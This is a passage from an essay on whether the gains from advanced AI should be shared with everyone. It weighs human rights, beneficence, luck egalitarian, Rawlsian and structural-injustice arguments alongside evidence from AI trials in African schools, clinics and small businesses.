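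Their better reply is that the minimum people can claim depends partly on when they live. Nobody in 1980 had a right to HIV treatment, because none existed, but withholding it today looks like a serious wrong. If AI makes good diagnosis or tutoring cheap enough to offer to everyone, the minimum standard for health care and education should rise, and more people will fall below it.

Another objection is that the claim lapses once people have the essentials. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that it does. In the earlier example where the three groups end up with incomes of 3, 10 and 150, the middle group gains nothing from the technology. If an income of 10 pays for a decent life, nobody in that group can complain on human rights grounds. A rising minimum delays the point at which the claim lapses but doesn't remove it. The argument can support a strong claim for the poorest people, but it can't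 show that everyone has a claim to benefit.

The legal right to science has no such cut-off. The UN committee says the right has intrinsic value and also helps secure other rights, so in principle even a well-fed, healthy person has it. One could try to extend the moral argument in the same way, by treating a share in scientific progress as part of a decent life, but a treaty provision gives someone who doubts this little reason to accept it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh turn to other arguments, beginning with the duty to help others when doing so requires little sacrifice.

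### Who has to help when states fail?

The Covenant places its duties on states, so an AI developer could object that the poor have no claim against the company. The UN committee also addresses states, saying that they must regulate the multinational companies they can control, including when those companies act abroad, and provide remedies for people the companies harm. The preamble to the Universal Declaration is broader and calls on "every organ of society" to promote respect for human rights. That could include a company, but promoting respect for a right is much less demanding than supplying a medicine.

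The moral reply is that a duty remains when the party first responsible for it fails to meet it. A patient whose government can't afford a drug still needs it. On the institutional view described earlier, the duty then passes to richer states or others able to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe this outward spread with the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's phrase "waves of duty". If one company controls the only treatment, the duty will reach that company fairly quickly, because nobody else is as able to help.

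Drug companies have sometimes acted as though they had such a duty. *Delivering Phage Products to Combat Antibiotic Resistance in Developing Countries* describes how five of them agreed with UNAIDS and the World Health Organization in 2000 to supply HIV drugs to developing countries at reduced prices. Very few people there were treated in the next few years, which suggests that voluntary discounts were not enough.

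The duty is harder to assign when many parties could help. Several AI companies might have systems good enough for the same clinic, and each could wait for the others to act. It also matters why the government failed. Helping a government that has no money is straightforward, but covering for one that spends its money on something else may encourage it to keep doing so. That risk is a reason to keep pressing the government, but a weak reason to leave its citizens untreated in the meantime, since they didn't decide how the money was spent.

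Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone has to do more than their fair share. Suppose ten companies each owe $10 million towards a $100 million health programme. Four pay and six refuse, leaving it $60 million short. Liam Murphy argues that the four have done enough, because each person's duty is limited to what it would be if everybody complied. Otherwise the six could increase the burden on the four by refusing. Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska defend a duty to take up the slack, which here could mean another $15 million from each of the four.

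Murphy is right that this would be unfair to the four companies. But the patients have done nothing wrong, and losing their treatment is usually much worse for them than paying $15 million is for a large company. The case for having the four cover the shortfall is therefore stronger, at least while the extra cost is bearable. The four would have a fair complaint against the six and a good case for being repaid. If the cost kept growing as more companies dropped out, Murphy's limit would look more reasonable.

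Governments faced a version of this problem in 2025, when international funding for HIV programmes fell by 18 per cent. The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress* reports that contributions from the United States, the largest donor, fell by 26 per cent. According to UNAIDS, domestic funding in low- and middle-income countries rose by 4 per cent and made up around 60 per cent of the $17.6 billion available. On those figures, the countries added about $0.4 billion of their own and lost about $1.5 billion from abroad, so they replaced roughly a quarter of the loss. Governments moved quickly to protect treatment, but prevention services suffered badly, and fewer people started treatment for the first time.

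## Is there a duty to share when sharing costs little?

The human rights argument no longer applies once people have the essentials, but most people could still gain from help. A duty to do good for others, called beneficence, might therefore support a wider claim to the benefits of AI.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for such a duty in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into destitute refugees. Singer argued that giving them money was a duty, though most people regarded it as admirable but optional. In his example, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. He argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can easily save a starving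 refugee ought to do that too.

### How much good must one do?

Singer offered two versions of the principle behind the example. The stronger one requires people to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. According to course notes from Pomona College, this version is strong because it allows so few exceptions. A rich person might have to keep giving until giving another dollar would hurt them as much as it helped someone else. The weaker version requires people to help only when they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. It would still require someone to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, but it might not require them to give up the money for their own child's education.

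Act consequentialism goes further than either version, because it treats anything less than the best overall result as wrong. If a company could do more good by giving its AI away than by selling it, the company would have to give it away. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say act consequentialism supports the universal benefit claim fairly directly, because a transformational technology can do so much good.

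The best overall result may leave some people out. Suppose it costs $1 a month to serve someone in a city and $100 a month to serve someone in a remote village, and each would gain equally. A consequentialist with a limited budget would serve a hundred people in the city before one villager. They wouldn't think the villager had any complaint, whereas the universal benefit claim implies that the villager does, even if the cost outweighs it.

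Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want an argument that people with different moral views can accept, so they start from the principle that people ought to do a very great good when it would require little sacrifice. They think the developers of an advanced technology are often in this position, and that it would then be wrong for them not to spread the benefits widely. This principle is weaker than act consequentialism, which they don't rely on because many philosophers reject it. Critics say that act consequentialism demands too much, allows harm to some people for the sake of larger gains to others, and leaves too little room for rights.

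This duty doesn't end once people's basic needs are met. In the earlier example, the middle group had an income of 10 and gained nothing, and they had no complaint under the human rights argument. But if the technology's owners could double that income at little cost to themselves, then under the weak principle they should. The duty would be stronger if the group's need were greater.

This wider scope makes the principle less certain. Singer's pond example is about preventing something terrible, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's principle also covers making a good life better. If a company could double a comfortable office worker's income by pressing a button, refusing would be mean and perhaps wrong, but much less clearly wrong than leaving a child to drown. The weak principle is therefore most convincing when people lack essentials, which the human rights argument already covers, and least convincing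 in the cases that argument doesn't cover.

A duty to do good need not be owed to anyone in particular. A donor who can afford to build only one well may choose between two villages, and the village left without one can't say that the donor owed it a well. Similarly, a company can violate a duty of beneficence by keeping every benefit to itself, but a further argument is needed to show that each person has a claim on that company.

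### Does sharing really cost little?

Training a leading AI model is very expensive, but the company has already spent that money whether or not it shares the model. Sharing adds only the cost of serving extra people. When Volvo opened its seat belt patent, other carmakers paid to make the belts. An AI model is different because every answer uses time on scarce specialised computers. When those computers are fully occupied, the company can't sell the hours it gives away or use them for research. It could publish the model instead, but then others would have to pay for the computers, and the company would lose much of its ability to charge.

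It makes sense to ignore the cost of building a model only after someone has built it. If investors expect companies to have to give away each finished model, they have less reason to pay for the next one. The cost of a general practice of sharing therefore includes lost investment in future models. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers need a fair return partly for this reason.

Running costs also vary widely with the model and the task. In a Kenyan trial described below, AI advice cost about four cents per patient. But *TEAS* (2026), which proposes standards for AI in education, calculates that a single 30-minute session with Google's Gemini 3 Pro would cost more than a full year's budget of about $0.34 per student. A much smaller model might be good enough. One scored 2.2 out of 3 for teaching by asking questions, compared with 2.5 for Gemini, though the test had only five questions.

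Small costs per person can add up to a large total. Suppose a company can serve a billion more people for $1 per person per month, and each person gains the equivalent of $50 a year. The service costs $12 billion a year and produces $50 billion in benefits, a net gain of $38 billion. For someone living on $3 a day, $50 is more than two weeks' income. But if the company makes $5 billion a year in profit, paying for the service would turn that into a $7 billion loss.

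The company might not have to give anything away. If it charged each user $12 a year, it would cover its costs and the users would still be $38 better off. The duty would then mainly concern people who can't afford the $12 or can't tell in advance that the service is worth it. The company could instead give each person $12 in cash, which would be a better gift than the AI service if the service were worth only $10 to them, but not if it were worth $50.

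### Little compared with what?

Whether $12 billion is a "little" cost depends on what it is compared with. It is less than a quarter of the benefit but more than twice the company's profit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, think the cost matters most in relation to the good it can achieve. They contrast this with the philosopher Richard Miller's view that the absolute cost always matters, so a moral principle can be too demanding even when others would gain more than the person following it would lose.

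The relative view makes it much easier to show that AI companies should share, but it undermines the weak principle's main attraction, which is that it seems to require so little. Suppose a cost counts as little whenever it is less than a quarter of the benefit. You would then have to give up $10,000 whenever strangers would gain more than $40,000 from it. While many people remain very poor, such opportunities will keep coming, so the principle would soon require nearly as much as Singer's stronger version. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that morality can sometimes impose substantial costs. That is surely right, but somebody who accepted the weak principle because it was undemanding has not agreed to bear substantial costs.

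The absolute view therefore fits the weak principle better, though it protects companies less than it might appear to. A company can't suffer hardship itself, so its losses matter because of the people who bear them. If the $12 billion came from ten billionaires, their daily lives might hardly change, but if it came equally from ten million people saving for retirement, each would lose $1,200 a year. Someone who follows Miller could reasonably ask a great deal of the billionaires and much less of the savers.

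Small costs can also add up. After serving one billion people, the company could serve another billion, or give the first billion a better model, and each step might look affordable by itself. This is a common form of the demandingness objection, and it suggests that any limit should apply to the total sacrifice over time. Even a strict consequentialist would want the company to stop before it went bankrupt, because a bankrupt company can't help anybody, but its owners might have to give up everything they didn't need to keep it running.

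Some philosophers doubt that there is any duty to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the libertarian Jan Narveson in connection with the view that it would be good for developers to benefit humanity but morality doesn't require it. On this view, a company that refused to share would be ungenerous but would do nothing wrong, as long as it hadn't harmed or cheated anyone. The view is consistent, but it seems to imply that walking past the drowning child is also merely ungenerous, which few people believe. A more plausible position is that it's wrong to refuse easy help but also wrong for the state to force people to give it. Libertarians also usually think that people must keep their promises, so a company that attracted staff or donations by promising to benefit everyone might owe something even without a general duty to help.

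### Does access to AI do people much good?

The example assumed a $50 gain, but randomised trials in poorer countries give a better idea of what people actually gain. Researchers use a lottery to decide who gets an AI tool, then compare those who got it with those who didn't.

Some of the best results come from schools. Researchers report these in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

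In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme at nine state schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Just over half of the eligible students volunteered, and a lottery decided which of them could take part. Those selected worked in pairs for six weeks with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while teachers kept them on task. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the students who weren't selected. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. But the programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions, or 18 extra hours of supervised study, and the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than the extra time.

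Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that largely avoided this problem, because students used AI during their normal maths lessons. The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 classes at 12 schools. Half the classes used Gemini for half of their lessons over eight weeks, and their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an independent firm wrote and ran the exams. The final analysis covered 1,423 students, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, the loss of students was unrelated to which group they were in.

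Both research teams say these gains equal more than a year of ordinary schooling. The gains equal that much schooling partly because students in poorer countries usually progress slowly, at roughly 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year based on figures in the two reports. Both trials measured learning soon after the lessons, so neither can show whether the gains last.

The evidence from health care is less encouraging. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Treatment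 failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the result was also compatible with no benefit.

There were some signs of better care, as clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans and their patients spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller improvement. The clinics already had good quality controls, and newer models may give better advice. But better advice may not improve care if clinicians don't follow it. Doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a serious warning. They judged its output mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of them, yet clinicians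 fully followed the advice in only 20 per cent.

Even a small benefit could be worth having when the model costs four cents per patient. The researchers' central estimate is that AI would prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. That would be $8 in model costs for each failure prevented, excluding the other costs of installing and maintaining the system. If the estimate is right, the case for sharing would rest much more on the low cost than on the size of the benefit.

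### Who gained, and who didn't?

An AI tool can also make some people worse off. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* describes a 2023 experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half received an adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the others received an online training guide. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal article on the experiment, reports no significant average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while stronger ones may have gained more than 15 per cent.

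Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker businesses more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or buy advertising, which reduced their margins or raised their costs. Stronger ones picked ideas that suited them, as when one car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers. Giving everyone this adviser would not have met the universal benefit claim, because it would have failed the people who most needed help.

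Students who started ahead also gained more in the school trials. In Nigeria, students at every level gained, but those with higher marks or better-off families gained more. In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting maths skill. If that pattern holds across the range, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. The Nigerian programme did narrow the gap between girls and boys, because girls started behind and gained more.

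Researchers don't yet know how to make the weakest users gain the most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) notes that AI's effect on inequality depends on how schools and others deploy it, but that nobody has identified which feature of deployment determines the effect. There is little trial evidence so far on AI in farming, on which many of the world's poorest people depend. Researchers have designed a trial of an advice chatbot in 600 Kenyan villages (*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, AEA RCT Registry). A trial of AI advice for small farmers in Ethiopia is due to run until January 2028 (*Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, AEA RCT Registry, 2026).

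The good results so far, in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, came from students who had trained teachers, prepared lessons and a computer for every two people as well as a chatbot. De Simone and colleagues cite research from Turkey in which AI harmed students' learning when they used it as a crutch, but did better with prompts designed to protect learning. They also estimate that the Nigerian programme produced the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary schooling per $100. Each student gained 1.5 to 2 years, which implies a cost of roughly $50 to $60 per student. Copilot was free, so almost all of that money must have gone on other things.

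This weakens the argument that there is a duty to share because sharing costs little. Access to a chatbot alone may be cheap, but it has not reliably done people much good, and the programmes that worked cost far more than $1 a month. They may still be excellent value, and governments or donors could share the cost with AI companies. But De Simone and colleagues could run their programme only in schools that already had a computer lab, and a duty that covers only cheap help would do least for students in schools without one.

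## Do fairness and justice between countries require sharing the gains?

A student whose school has no computer lab didn't choose the school or the country it is in. Even someone who doubts that we have a general duty to do good might think it unfair for the gains from AI to depend on where people are born. Philosophers who think so disagree about why. Some think the bad luck is unfair in itself, and would be even if rich and poor countries had never dealt with each other. Others think people owe each other fairness only when they live under common rules, so for them the answer depends on what kind of rules the world economy has.

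### How much depends on where people live?

In *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2015), the economist Branko Milanovic estimated how much people's incomes depend on their country. He used household surveys from 118 countries, home to 94 per cent of the world's population. Within each country, he ranked people by household income per person and divided them into 100 equal groups. He expressed incomes in 2008 prices and adjusted them so that a dollar bought roughly the same amount everywhere.

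He then tried to predict each group's income from only two facts about its country. One was GDP per person, meaning average economic output. The other was the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all incomes are equal, to 100, when one person has everything. In simplified form, the equation was:

ln(income) = *a* + *b* × ln(GDP per person) + *c* × Gini + error

The error term covers everything else, including effort, talent, family and chance. Milanovic's estimate of *b* was 0.87, so incomes were about 9 per cent higher in a country with 10 per cent more GDP per person. Each extra point of inequality went with incomes about 1.5 per cent lower, averaged across the groups. GDP per person and inequality together explained 66 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of income, or 61 per cent when he gave more weight to populous countries. Country of residence alone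 explained 73 per cent, or 66 per cent with that weighting. The version that explained the least, at 48 per cent, used average years of schooling instead of GDP.

These figures describe variation across the whole world, so they don't mean that two-thirds of a nurse's salary comes from her country. They are based on where people live rather than where they were born, but this makes little difference because fewer than 3 per cent of people lived outside their country of birth. The variation that country doesn't explain includes the effects of having rich parents or being male, as well as effort, so the full role of luck must be larger.

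The article puts the advantage of living in the United States rather than the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in the sample, at 355 per cent, which can't be right. Its own results imply a typical Congolese income of about $185 a year, and 355 per cent more than that is only about $840. The poorest 1 per cent of Americans had around $2,500, more than 13 times the typical Congolese income, so the average American's advantage must have been far greater than 355 per cent.

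Milanovic found that the share of global inequality accounted for by differences between countries fell from 81 per cent in 1988 to 70 per cent in 2008, mainly because China and India grew quickly. The share may well have changed since. VoxEU's *Income inequality and citizenship* predicts that the advantage of living in a rich country, which it calls "citizenship rent", will shrink but would persist even after a century of much faster growth in poor countries. Our World in Data's *Global Inequality of Opportunity* (2019) concludes that birthplace is also the strongest influence on life expectancy and education. According to UNICEF figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country.

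### Is this unfair, or only unlucky?

Luck egalitarians think it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. On this view, facts like Milanovic's describe an injustice, because nobody earns their birthplace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that lucky people should help reduce the unfairness, and that sharing transformational technology is a powerful way to do so. They see an advantage in not having to explain how the inequality arose. The argument doesn't depend on settling historical disputes about colonialism or trade.

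The luck egalitarian argument also covers people whom the human rights argument leaves out. The middle group in the worked example already has enough to live on, but its members are much worse off than the richest group. If that is only because of where they were born, a luck egalitarian will think they have been treated unfairly.

Suppose a technology left the richest group's income at 50 and raised the incomes of the other two groups. The universal benefit claim would entitle the richest to some of the gain, but a luck egalitarian would see no reason to give them any. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the argument as applying to everyone, and it does apply to people in every country, but it gives a claim only to those who are worse off than others. It is therefore an argument for narrowing gaps.

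Narrowing gaps can't be the only aim. In the worked example, the income gap between the richest and poorest groups grows in all four outcomes. If a small gap were all that mattered, never using the technology would be best, even though outcome B triples the income of the poorest. Critics call this the levelling-down objection. Most luck egalitarians reply that fairness is one value among several and that helping people matters too. This reply is sensible, but it means that someone who prefers B relies partly on beneficence.

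A deeper disagreement is whether bad luck creates duties for anyone. Imagine two islands, one fertile and one barren, that have never been in contact. When sailors from the fertile island reach the barren one, most people would say they ought to help if the inhabitants are starving, but far fewer would say they must hand over part of every harvest if the inhabitants are merely poorer. Robert Nozick thought that nobody may enforce such a transfer unless the richer side had done something wrong. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness matters a good deal in ordinary moral life and gives people reasons to act. They also suggest that justice can have several sources, so the case for sharing doesn't have to rest on luck alone. In light of the island example, they seem right to look for another source, because the intuition that bad luck alone creates duties is weakest where nobody lacks essentials.

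### Why share technology instead of money?

If some people have worse lives through bad luck, it isn't obvious why the remedy should be AI rather than money, which would let them buy what they need most. Philosophers call this a question about the currency of justice, meaning what people ought to have in fairer amounts. The argument from bad luck would also apply to wealth from oil or farmland, since nobody chooses to be born near an oilfield.

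Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that access to earlier general-purpose technologies strongly shaped the opportunities people had in different countries. Technology also affects what people can do later, because economies and public services reorganise around it. Rich countries aren't making the large transfers of money that fairness might require, which gives those who control a technology more reason to act themselves.

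None of this quite shows that people have a claim to technology rather than money. A country with enough money could have bought steam engines, and if governments don't transfer money, an AI company can give it away as easily as it gives away a service. A better reason to share technology is that people can't buy some of its benefits individually. With $50, a farmer in Malawi can buy seed, but she can't buy a national weather service or a reliable electricity grid. Sharing technology may also cost the giver less than the recipient gains, as with the AI service in the earlier example. Where neither reason applies, giving money will often be better, which is consistent with the universal benefit claim.

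Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, prefer to measure capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed this approach because people differ in how well they can turn the same resources into a good life. For example, a chatbot is less useful to someone who can't read or whose language it handles badly. Equal access could therefore produce very unequal benefits, as it did in the school trials where stronger students gained more. Nussbaum lists ten capabilities, including health, practical reason and play, and thinks everyone should reach a minimum level of each. But like a human right, a minimum level gives no further claim to someone who has already reached it.

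### What Rawls required of a single society

The American philosopher John Rawls shifted attention from luck to institutions. He applied his principles of justice to the "basic structure" of society, which includes the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. These institutions assign rights and divide the gains from cooperation. They shape people's lives from birth, and people can't easily opt out of them.

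Rawls thought a just basic structure would guarantee everyone the same basic liberties. It would also provide fair equality of opportunity, so that people of similar ability had similar prospects whatever their class or race. Under what he called the difference principle, any remaining inequalities in income and wealth would have to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This principle favors B in the worked example, but it allows the richest group to have 90 only if no other workable arrangement would give the poorest more. If a tax could raise the poorest from 3 to 4 without damaging anyone's liberties or opportunities, B would be unjust too.

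In an earlier paper, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel applied these principles to AI within one society. He argues that AI has become part of how the basic structure works, because courts, welfare offices and banks already use it to help decide who gets bail, benefits or a loan. Rawls wanted rules to stop many separate decisions that might each look reasonable from adding up to severe inequality, and AI can make that inequality build up faster. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's observation that when a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk, their loan becomes more expensive, which makes them more likely to default.

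Gabriel concludes that AI in these roles must meet a standard of public justification. A bank could not defend its use of a secret algorithm merely by saying it raised profits. The systems must also protect people's liberties and produce fair results, with particular attention to the worst off. Treating applicants identically may not be enough, because they start from unequal positions.

This argument is mostly about how institutions use AI, not who should receive the money it earns. But the basic structure includes property law and the organisation of the economy, so if AGI came to produce much of a country's income, the difference principle would also apply to the taxes and ownership rules that divide that income.

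Rawls did not extend the difference principle to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* explains that he thought states should treat one another fairly, but that this involved no redistribution between them. He did accept a duty to help very poor societies until they could run decent institutions. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined two equally wealthy countries, one of which decides to industrialise and save while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Some decades later the industrial country is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it for the other's benefit.

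The example is persuasive for the adults who made the decision but less so for their grandchildren, who had no part in it. It also fits AGI badly, because most countries have never had a realistic chance of building a leading AI company, so one can't say they turned it down.

### Extending the principles to the world

Several philosophers think Rawls's reasons for requiring justice within a state also apply between states. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw on three features of the world economy that these philosophers emphasise. People in different countries cooperate on a huge scale, treaties and sanctions force them to follow common rules, and the system profoundly affects people who never agreed to it. AI has all three. A chip may combine an American design, Taiwanese manufacturing and African minerals. Governments use export controls to decide who can buy it. An AI model running on that chip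 could put someone in Manila out of work.

If these features make a country's basic structure subject to principles of justice, it is hard to see why they wouldn't matter globally. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney argue that principles like Rawls's should therefore apply to everyone. On this view, a child in Chad should have the same opportunities as an equally able child in Canada, and global inequalities should work to the advantage of the world's worst off. This is an enormous demand, and it would apply to all kinds of income, not just income from AGI.

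Thomas Pogge puts more weight on harm. As Sahebi and Formosa explain, he thinks people in rich countries are connected to the global poor by a shared history that includes colonialism and slavery, by their use of the same natural resources, and by a single economic order that keeps many people poor. One of his examples is the international resource privilege, which lets whoever controls a country sell its oil or minerals, even if they seized power by force. Buyers abroad become the legal owners, and the money helps the regime stay in power. Pogge concludes that people who benefit from institutions like this should work to reform them. His argument can appeal even to libertarians, because it rests on a duty not to harm people.

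### Nagel's reply

In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel rejects the extension and separates humanitarian duties from justice. Humanitarian duties, such as the one in his earlier remark about starvation, depend on how badly off people are in absolute terms. Justice, as he uses the word, concerns how people fare compared with each other, and it can be violated even when nobody is close to starving.

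Part of Nagel's argument comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could work out what justice required but couldn't achieve it without a government. Nagel thinks this is true even of people who care about others. A fair tax system, for example, depends on large numbers of people paying. Most might be willing, but they need to know that others will pay too, and only a legal system with the power to enforce its rules can give them that assurance. In a world without a common government, a person who wants global justice has no such system to support.

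A defender of global justice could agree and conclude that people ought to create stronger global institutions. Nagel denies that justice requires this. He argues that justice is an associative obligation, one that arises from a particular relationship, like the obligations of parents. Parents must look after their children, but nobody has to have children. Similarly, fellow citizens owe each other justice because they share a state, but they have no duty to form a similar union with everyone else.

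According to Nagel, the state is special because citizens have two roles in it. *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes, quotes his explanation. Citizens must obey the laws, but the state also makes those laws in their name, so they share responsibility for them. They can therefore ask why they should accept laws that allow arbitrary inequalities. Foreigners are not entitled to that justification. If border guards turn away a farmer who wants to sell her crops in a richer country, Nagel thinks that country's government needs to show only that the policy doesn't violate her human rights. The same would presumably apply to a government that stopped its AI companies from serving her.

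The view fits how many people think about their other relationships. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* points out that defenders of the view compare the ties between citizens with those between family members. Someone who thinks parents may do more for their own children than for strangers' children already accepts that relationships can create special duties.

But the two roles are a doubtful basis for such a sharp boundary. In the Pomona College notes, a student objects that sharing responsibility for a law seems to have little to do with whether arbitrary inequality is wrong. Others asked about dictatorships. If people have a claim to equality partly because they share responsibility for the laws, then those with no political power would seem to have a weaker claim than citizens of a democracy, when their claim should be stronger.

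International rules are a further problem for Nagel's argument. The trade agreement described earlier, for example, helped keep HIV drugs expensive. Nagel could reply that governments had chosen to join it. But a patient in a developing country had not made that choice, and leaving the trading system would have been very costly for her government. She had to live with the rule much as she had to live with a national law.

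### Something between charity and equality

That patient's complaint goes beyond humanitarian need, but it isn't a demand for equal prospects with people in Switzerland. In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("No justice outside the state?"), Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel (2006) try to make room for complaints like hers. They think one can accept that full equality matters only among citizens and still reject Nagel's conclusion that everyone else is owed only humanitarian help. In their view, bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization can have intermediate duties, including giving some weight to the interests of everyone their rules affect and accounting for their decisions.

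This view seems more plausible than Nagel's sharp boundary, because relationships between countries vary so much. A single trade deal creates weaker ties than a body that sets rules for nearly every economy. But the view is also much less definite, since people can give some weight to a person's interests and still decide against her.

AI regulation would be a natural place to apply it. Sahebi and Formosa cite the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of three dominant approaches to digital regulation, in the United States, China and the European Union. They argue that other countries will largely have to follow these powers' rules, with little or no say in them. This complaint is mainly about governance, but the rules also affect who gains. For example, if the major powers agreed on safety tests that only the largest companies could afford, they might exclude developers in poorer countries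 without even considering them.

Suppose that AGI doubles incomes in the United States and leaves a teacher in Ghana exactly where she was, with enough to live on.

| View | Does she have a complaint of justice? | What could she ask for? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck egalitarianism | Yes, because her birthplace was bad luck | A smaller gap between her prospects and an American's |
| Beitz and Caney | Yes, because the world economy needs just rules | Fair opportunities worldwide, with priority for people poorer than she is |
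| Pogge | Yes, if unfair global rules keep her poor | Reform of those rules |
| Cohen and Sabel | Yes, if global rules ignore her interests | Rules that take her interests into account |
| Nagel | Not against Americans | Nothing from them as a matter of justice, though she may have claims on her own state |

All five views would support helping someone who was starving, though some would call this a duty of humanity rather than justice. The disagreement matters most for the billions of people who are neither destitute nor rich. It matters less for an office worker in Lyon who gains nothing from AGI. She is among the richest people in the world, so a luck egalitarian would want others to gain first, and she could turn to France's tax system and public services before claiming anything from American companies.

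### Must AI developers help repair an unjust economy?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that because the world economy is unjust, those who control advanced technology have a responsibility to use its benefits to help correct that injustice. They draw partly on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used the term "structural injustice" to describe ordinary social processes putting large groups at risk of deprivation or domination while giving others far greater opportunities.

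Such an injustice can arise without any individual wrongdoer. A technology company may buy minerals at the market price from a smelter, which buys them from a mine. The mine pays the usual local wage, and the miners accept it because they have no better option. Everyone may have obeyed the law, and the miners may still be doing dangerous work for very little money. Young thought that everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, and that those with more power have a larger share. She thought that looking for someone to blame was usually the wrong response.

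The argument starts from the claim that the world economy is unjust. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the extent of hunger and inequality as strong initial evidence, but it isn't enough by itself, because a drought can cause hunger even under fair rules. The specific practices they cite are better evidence. Besides the resource privilege, these include trade rules that protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poorer countries to foreign competition, and the difficulty of holding multinational companies liable for harm they do abroad.

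Estimates of the total damage are much less certain. Sahebi and Formosa cite two studies in which the anthropologist Jason Hickel and colleagues estimate how much rich countries have drained from low- and middle-income countries. One puts the loss at $62 trillion between 1960 and 2018, or roughly $1 trillion a year. The other puts it at $242 trillion between 1990 and 2015, or over $9 trillion a year. Such estimates depend heavily on what researchers think the goods and labour should have cost, which is much of what people disagree about.

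The argument must then connect the injustice to AI developers. Sahebi and Formosa describe an AI supply chain that relies on minerals and low-paid work from poorer countries, so developers contribute to the kind of process Young had in mind. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that developers benefit from the system and have an unusual ability to improve people's lives. But ability is a reason to help whether or not the economy is unjust, so that part of the case is about beneficence rather than justice. Contributing to the system and benefiting from it are reasons more specific to justice, but they also apply to carmakers, banks and anyone who owns a phone.

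It is harder to show that developers should respond by sharing AI. Suppose a company saves $50 million a year because unfair rules keep down the price of the minerals it buys. It would seem to owe the miners and their communities about $50 million, along with some effort to change the rules. Giving the whole world a free chatbot would neither repay the miners nor change the rules. Young's own account also points towards political change, such as supporting stricter mining standards even if they raise costs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh partly recognise this, suggesting in a footnote that technologists may have a further responsibility to help build fairer legal institutions.

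Sharing AI's benefits could still be part of the repair. If unfair trade rules have held back a country's industries for decades, access to AI might help it catch up and might be easier to arrange than a new trade treaty. So if the global economy is unjust, AI developers have a duty to do a fair share of the repair by whatever means work best. This does not mean that each person is owed part of the gains from AI, because some people have lost nothing from the injustice and others have profited from it.

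### Dependence and past wrongs

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention two further arguments without developing them. The first is that wide access to advanced technology could reduce domination by limiting the power of those who control it. In political philosophy, domination means being subject to someone else's unchecked power, even if they never use it, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. The second is that wide access may help people deal with each other as equals. Adam Smith observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone without a phone or internet access may be at a similar disadvantage now.

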